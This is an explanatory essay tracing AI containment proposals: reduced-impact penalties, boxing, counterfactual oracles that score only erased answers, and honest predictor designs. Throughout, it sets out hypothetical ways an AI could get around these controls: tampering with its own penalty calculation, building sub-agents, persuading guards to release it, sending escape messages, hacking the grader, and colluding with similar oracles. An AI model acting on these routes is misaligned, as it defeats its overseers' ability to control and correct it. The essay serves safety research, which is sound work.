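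Commenters on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* suggested that the AI might discover new physics that allowed, for instance, a faster-than-light drive, and escape the region that the penalty covers. Armstrong conceded that the approach fails if the AI can break physics as people understand it, but said the same was true of any AI design. One commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI with a crude goal has every reason to search for a gap in its penalty, while an AI that shares human values isn't looking for a way to abandon them if its designers have made a mistake. For example, if P's physics is slightly wrong, the AI with a crude goal might build a device that does nothing according to P but in fact destroys the world.

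The comparison world may also contain an AI. If the signal fails and the engineers try again, the baseline includes a takeover by the second AI, so the first AI is not penalized for taking over. Waiting before the second attempt doesn't solve this, because both AIs could build devices that go off on the same later date.

Armstrong proposed sending the signal through an extra stage that has a 1% chance of blocking it, and preventing people from finding out which stage failed. If the original stage fails one time in a million, people who see a failure will be 99.99% sure that the extra stage blocked the signal. They won't conclude that their theories are wrong, and they can agree beforehand not to try again. They might break that agreement with a comet approaching.

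The full 2013 formula mostly avoids the difficulty. In its comparison world the gas types the right coordinates, so nobody learns that the signal failed. People may still build more AIs because this one seems to have worked. Armstrong required that they learn of its success only through the output channel, so that they would do the same in both worlds.

The AI also calculates its own penalty and might tamper with the calculation. One commenter pointed out that if it changed its probability module, P′, to give every event a probability of zero, the penalty would disappear. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* suggests defining the module by its code, so that altering the working copy would not change the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein agree that P′ needs an abstract definition, but they worry about estimates made elsewhere in the AI, such as when it processes data before passing them to P′.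 They also expect an AI whose goal depends on its own probabilities to rewrite that goal if it can. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too. Their paper leaves open this problem, which could undo the whole design.

An AI can also act through other AIs that it builds. *High impact from low impact* describes this danger for a pair of laser-aiming AIs, each of which assumes that the other's signal will fail. One of them could build an agent that behaves well if the assumption is true and wildly if it is false. The single AI of 2013 is less able to do this, because its penalty covers everything that follows from its activation, including what its agents do.

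Small effects can add up across many AIs, though. If 1,000 AIs each leave independent traces with an expected ratio of 1.001, the combined ratio is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. For 10,000 AIs it is about 22,000. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch. They point out that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

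Finally, the penalty misses harm that leaves no trace. The AI could simulate people in its private room, and if those people can suffer, the penalty doesn't count their suffering once the room has been wiped. Armstrong mentioned that an AI could make people's deaths more pleasant without anyone being able to detect it, but it could also make them worse undetected.

This follows from the penalty's neutrality about values, which was a large part of its appeal. Some researchers expect that a neutral penalty that reliably prevents catastrophe would also prevent most useful work. Armstrong's design gets useful work done because people decide, based on their own values, what goes on the output channel.

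### Why not just use a box?

A commenter asked why anyone would write such an elaborate penalty when they could physically confine the AI and connect it by a single wire. Armstrong granted that, for the moment, there was little difference between his AI and a very well-boxed one. He called his design "an epistemic boxing, not a physical one", because the penalty affects what evidence the AI will leave behind.

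Other commenters saw an advantage in this, because a more intelligent AI is better at escaping from a box but also better at leaving no trace if that is its goal. Physical boxes also leak, since a computer with no network connection still gives off sound and radio waves, and the AI may be able to persuade its guards.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano a similar question in 2012. Christiano had described an AI in an insulated box that is penalized for its predictable effects outside the box over the next hour. After thirty minutes, a procedure destroys everything in the box except a stored answer, which people read once the hour is over. Yudkowsky asked whether this was better than an AI that cares only about the next hour, gives a short answer and is then blown up. Christiano replied that such an AI might break out and kill everyone within the hour to secure its reward, and that the penalty would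 discourage this. He described the proposal as a formal version of "stay in the box".

A box has the advantage of not depending on the AI's goal, whereas Armstrong's penalty works only if the builders can write X, the slice and P into that goal.

One commenter thought that anyone who could do this could almost as easily build coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Armstrong disagreed, because that AI would require solving moral problems, while reduced impact requires only "physics and position". His task does look smaller, but it is still much harder than building a wall.

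Builders could combine a box with a penalty, but people would still have to read the AI's answer. Armstrong told one commenter that his approach leaves the output channel as the only unsafe part of the system.

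## Can erasing the message make it safe?

The 2013 design does nothing to stop a manipulative message. In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong warned that the content of the output channel is "potentially very dangerous" and needs other precautions. In the comet case, he accepted only coordinates, and 40 bits leave little room for persuasion. But an AI that could send a page of text might use it to talk people into giving it control of the planet. The design would not penalize the AI for this, because the gas types the same page in the comparison world. The risk is more concrete now than in 2013, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did.

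### Two attempts from 2015

Exempting the output channel from the penalty felt like cheating to Armstrong, so in April 2015 he tried to do without the exemption. In *High impact from low impact*, the penalty covers the messages from both laser-aiming AIs, so an AI that put something persuasive in its coordinate would be penalized for the result. But each AI assumes that the other's signal will fail, so a harmful effect that required both messages would escape the penalty, as the laser shot does.

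*The AI, the best human advisor*, which Armstrong posted that July, puts a whole brain emulation, or software copy of a human brain, in the box with the AI. If the AI sends nothing, the emulation writes the message. Suppose the task is to make the users ten million dollars within a year. The emulation runs fast enough to do three weeks' thinking, and Armstrong gave it a 0.1% chance of finding advice that good, while the AI would almost certainly succeed. As in Armstrong and Levinstein's stock-picking example, the penalty is calculated with the success taken as known. The AI therefore has to send something that a very lucky human might have sent, and Armstrong thought a human with three weeks to think would be very unlikely to write a message that set off a takeover.

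A commenter pointed out that the lucky advice might make its users rich by causing a market crash or a civil war. How well the penalty prevents this depends on how humans usually get lucky. If one in 1,000 of the emulation's successful schemes involved a crash, an AI whose scheme always caused one would have a ratio of about 1,000. If half of them did, the ratio would be only 2. Armstrong wanted to restrict the method to modest goals that the emulation had at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of achieving, because strange explanations become a problem below that.

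### Scoring only the unread answers

In March 2016 Armstrong proposed a way to remove an AI's motive to manipulate its readers. The AI sits in a box with one output channel. After it writes its message, a random process occasionally deletes the message before anyone sees it, which is called the erasure event, E. Because E is rare, people nearly always get to read the message. But the AI scores points only when E happens, so it can't gain from anyone's reaction.

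Let u be some quantity between 0 and 1 that people want to know about, such as whether an event happens (1) or not (0). The AI's message is a single number, q. If E happens, its score is

−q² + 2qu

and otherwise its score is 0. If q and u don't affect the chance of erasure, the expected score is

P(E) × (−q² + 2q𝔼(u))

where 𝔼(u) is the AI's expectation of u in the case where nobody reads the message. The slope of the bracket with respect to q is −2q + 2𝔼(u), which is zero when q = 𝔼(u). The second derivative is −2, so this is a maximum, and the AI does best by reporting what it really expects.

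Suppose the AI expects u to be 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives −0.49 + 0.98, or 0.49, and reporting 0.5 gives −0.25 + 0.70, or 0.45. Both figures are multiplied by P(E), so the AI still does best by reporting the value it expects, however rare erasure is.

Armstrong had already recommended the trick for oracles generally in a short post, *An Oracle standard trick*. He explained in the comments that the AI acts as if nobody will read its message but doesn't have to believe this. One commenter thought it was a remarkably bad idea to build a mind that believes one thing and acts on another. But an AI can do this without being confused, just as someone choosing fire insurance thinks about what happens if the house burns down without expecting a fire.

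Chance plays a different part in each of Armstrong's designs:

| Design | What chance can remove | What the AI's goal does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Master and disciple, 2012 | The disciple's code, on its way along the wire | Penalises differences the code makes to the future |
| No back channels, November 2013 | The signal that switches the AI on | Penalises every trace of the AI except its message |
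| Erasure, March 2016 | The message, after the AI has written it | Gives points only if the message disappears |

The 2012 and 2013 designs penalise the AI for its impact, so it tries to make two possible futures look alike. The 2016 AI has no impact penalty and places no value on people's reactions to its message, and its designers don't need a slice of the future, an idealised reasoner or the right amount of noise.

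Erasing the message doesn't discourage the AI from acting by other routes, though. If it reports honestly, its expected score is P(E) × 𝔼(u)², which rises with 𝔼(u), so an AI that could leave its box would have a motive to push u towards 1. Scoring it by the usual squared error, −(u − q)², would instead give it a motive to make u easier to predict. Armstrong therefore kept the AI in a box, which also stops people from finding out what an erased message contained.

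### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong posted a draft paper on such oracles in July 2016, under the heading *Three Oracle designs*. In the finished version, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke call an AI of this kind a counterfactual oracle. As a worst case, they assume that at least one message it could send would persuade people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward.

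If erasure doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system shuts it down. People read the answer only in this case, and only after the shutdown. The oracle therefore gets no reward for persuading people to release it, because its reward is already set at zero when they read the answer. If erasure does happen, the answer goes to an automatic grader, which waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The grader can use any proper scoring rule, such as the 2016 formula. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true expectation.

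To illustrate the idea, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company made its base profit, which ranged from 0 to 25. If investors and customers saw it, their reactions changed the profit to 70% of the base plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where the forecast was erased before anyone saw it.

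For a company with a base profit of 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6. Once people read this forecast, the profit becomes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6, or 7.8. A self-confirming prediction p must satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so it would be 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on erased cases but not on published ones. If every company comes up equally often, a perfectly trained oracle's published forecasts are typically wrong by 4 or 5.

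An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would learn to forecast 10.5 and be right, but partly because its forecast had raised the profit. The counterfactual oracle doesn't deliberately influence the profit. Its drawback is that it predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which isn't the situation its readers are in. The experiment shows only that the arithmetic works, since a network that outputs one number for each of 26 companies couldn't have manipulated anyone.

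### Questions the oracle can answer

The grader must be able to check the answer after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if, whenever an erasure happens, someone tests the treatment and the grader receives the result.

The comet passes this test if people ask where it will be when the laser fires, because telescopes can check the position and it doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the forecast. But erasure carries a risk here that it doesn't carry with company profits. If P(E) is one in 1,000, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that nobody gets the coordinates and the comet hits the Earth.

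Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid people from asking again after an erasure. Suppose an erasure hides the forecast for the company with a base profit of 6, and people ask another oracle, which forecasts 6. After they read this, the profit becomes 7.8. If the original oracle predicts this, its best forecast is 7.8. Since it always answers as if an erasure will happen, it will also forecast 7.8 when people do read its answer.

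Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect people to break this rule, because they will want answers to all their questions and can rephrase any whose answers were erased. A commenter under Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a world in which all n answers had been erased, probably leaving a very frustrated questioner. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, the chance of losing five in a row is one in ten billion, so the suggestion brings back the bizarre comparison worlds of the 2013 design. Armstrong preferred to make erasure rarer.

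Some questions make sense only if people act on the answer, such as which research project to fund. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle. People do read its answer, but it can only choose from a short list of answers they believe to be safe. Even if messages of up to 5 bits are safe, two oracles that each supply half of a 10-bit answer could together send a harmful message, unless people can check and reward one half before asking for the other.

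### Other oracles

Counterfactual oracles can also influence one another even if nobody repeats a question. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have one and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will see its own forecast, but it still accounts for people seeing the other's.

In the profit example, suppose people react to either oracle's forecast as they did in the experiment. If one oracle predicts 6, the other learns to predict 7.8, so the first learns to predict 8.88, and so on. The forecasts settle at 10.5, the self-confirming prediction that erasure was meant to avoid. The companies could prevent this by using the same random event to erase both forecasts, but they would have to cooperate with every competitor whose oracle people listen to.

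A subtler problem can arise even if nobody reads the other oracle's answers. A commenter under *Oracle paper* pointed out that an oracle might treat its own choice as evidence of what similar oracles do. If it sends a message designed to get oracles released, others that reason the same way have probably done so already. One of them may now be free and may release this one before this one shuts down. The message wouldn't cause that release, but an oracle that counts such evidence in favour of an action might still send it.

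Long answers carry a further risk. Suppose people ask the oracle to predict the text of a document that someone will write next year. If the oracle's message is erased, somebody might build a hostile AI during that year, and it could take control of the document and fill it with text designed to manipulate people in the world where the erasure didn't happen. An accurate oracle would predict that text, and people in that world would read it. This may be unlikely, because the hostile AI would have to make an effort to influence a world it isn't in, but it is still a good reason to ask for numbers instead of text.

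### Does the oracle care only about the present question?

The design depends on episodic reward, under which the oracle gains nothing from events after the current question. Another commenter under *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same escape message. Eventually someone would read the message and let the oracle out, and the oracle would collect its reward. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anyone reads the message. The commenter asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would behave. Armstrong answered that the designers give the oracle its reward, so they can define it to be episodic and train the oracle that way.

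This answers the objection only if training produces an AI that pursues the reward as its designers defined it. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that an oracle would learn to care about one question at a time, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it. An oracle that cared about its total accuracy over many questions could do just as well in training. That oracle would have a reason to skew its answers so that people asked it more questions, or easier ones.

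### Learning from rare events

If one answer in 1,000 is erased, the oracle learns from only one question in 1,000. Armstrong and O'Rourke's graph of the experiment doesn't show how slow this is, because it counts only the erased cases. Making erasure rarer, as Armstrong preferred, reduces the temptation to ask again but slows learning further. An untrained oracle gives more or less random answers, and people read nearly all of them. One could in principle be a dangerous message, although it is hard to see why a random string would be.

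Rubi and Johannes describe erasure in terms closer to ordinary machine learning. The random event selects a small share of the answers as training examples, people don't see those answers until the outcome is known, and the oracle updates only on those examples. This avoids having to score the answers people read as zero, which might teach the oracle that good answers are worthless.

Designers could start by training the oracle on historical data, but that data goes out of date as the world changes. They could then use occasional erasures to keep the oracle up to date. Because the random draw comes after the oracle has answered, the oracle can't behave differently on the examples that count.

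Armstrong also found that the design works with an ordinary sequence predictor, which has no reward to maximise. The predictor has a record of past events with a marker at each erasure, and it always predicts the next observation as if another marker had just appeared. People can compare its forecasts with and without the marker to see how much publication would matter. In the profit example, the two forecasts would be 6 and 10.5.

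In all these versions, the grader must be secure. During an erasure, the oracle's output reaches a machine that nobody is watching, and a message that hacked the machine could earn a perfect score. A grader that only measures how far a single number is from the recorded outcome leaves very little to hack, but a complex grader for long written answers would be a much easier target.

### Predictors that nobody rewards for influence

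*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adapts the idea for Scientist AI, a proposed system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. People would ask it how likely an event is, assuming that its answer has no effect, for instance because the answer is deleted immediately. A second copy of the system would then judge whether showing people the answer might do harm.

Here the question only assumes the deletion, which never has to happen, so no answers are lost and learning isn't slowed. But if the assumption contradicts what the system learned in training, any probability it gives is as valid as any other. Armstrong's design avoids this problem because it sometimes does erase the message, and the grader then records what follows.

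Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking about deleted answers. People who have read an answer know that it wasn't deleted, so if their reaction affects the outcome, the answer describes a situation they are not in. He would rather ask what will happen once they have read it, but then several answers may be self-confirming. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced, so an oracle that picks one of them sets her chance of success.

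Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule. In the simplest case, one end of the range is what would happen if the oracle declined to answer, and the other is the self-confirming prediction that repeated forecasts would reach from there. For the company with a base profit of 6, the range is 6 to 10.5. If people act on the midpoint, 8.25, the profit is 9.15, which is inside the range. The rule leaves the oracle no choice about what to report, but the range can be very wide. Under a version of the rule that includes all three of the founder's self-confirming predictions, she learns only that her chance of success is between 10% and 90%.

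Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, keep the part of Armstrong's idea that concerns training. Their version of Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after people read its answers can reward or correct it during training. But it may predict the effects of publishing an answer. If several answers would be self-confirming, ordinary code outside the predictor chooses between them by written rules that people can audit. Heitzig offers his rule as a way to make that choice. A separate check withholds answers that seem too likely to cause harm.

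An AI could turn out dangerous by accident, even if nothing in its training rewards influence. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with about the same training error. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training raised it at most a thousandfold, the risk would be no more than one in a million.

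They expect the share of dangerous predictors to be tiny because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They also expect training not to raise the share much, because nothing in the training signal favours that pattern. But a predictor that had developed hidden goals would make coordinated errors of this kind, so the guarantee holds only if training very rarely produces one.
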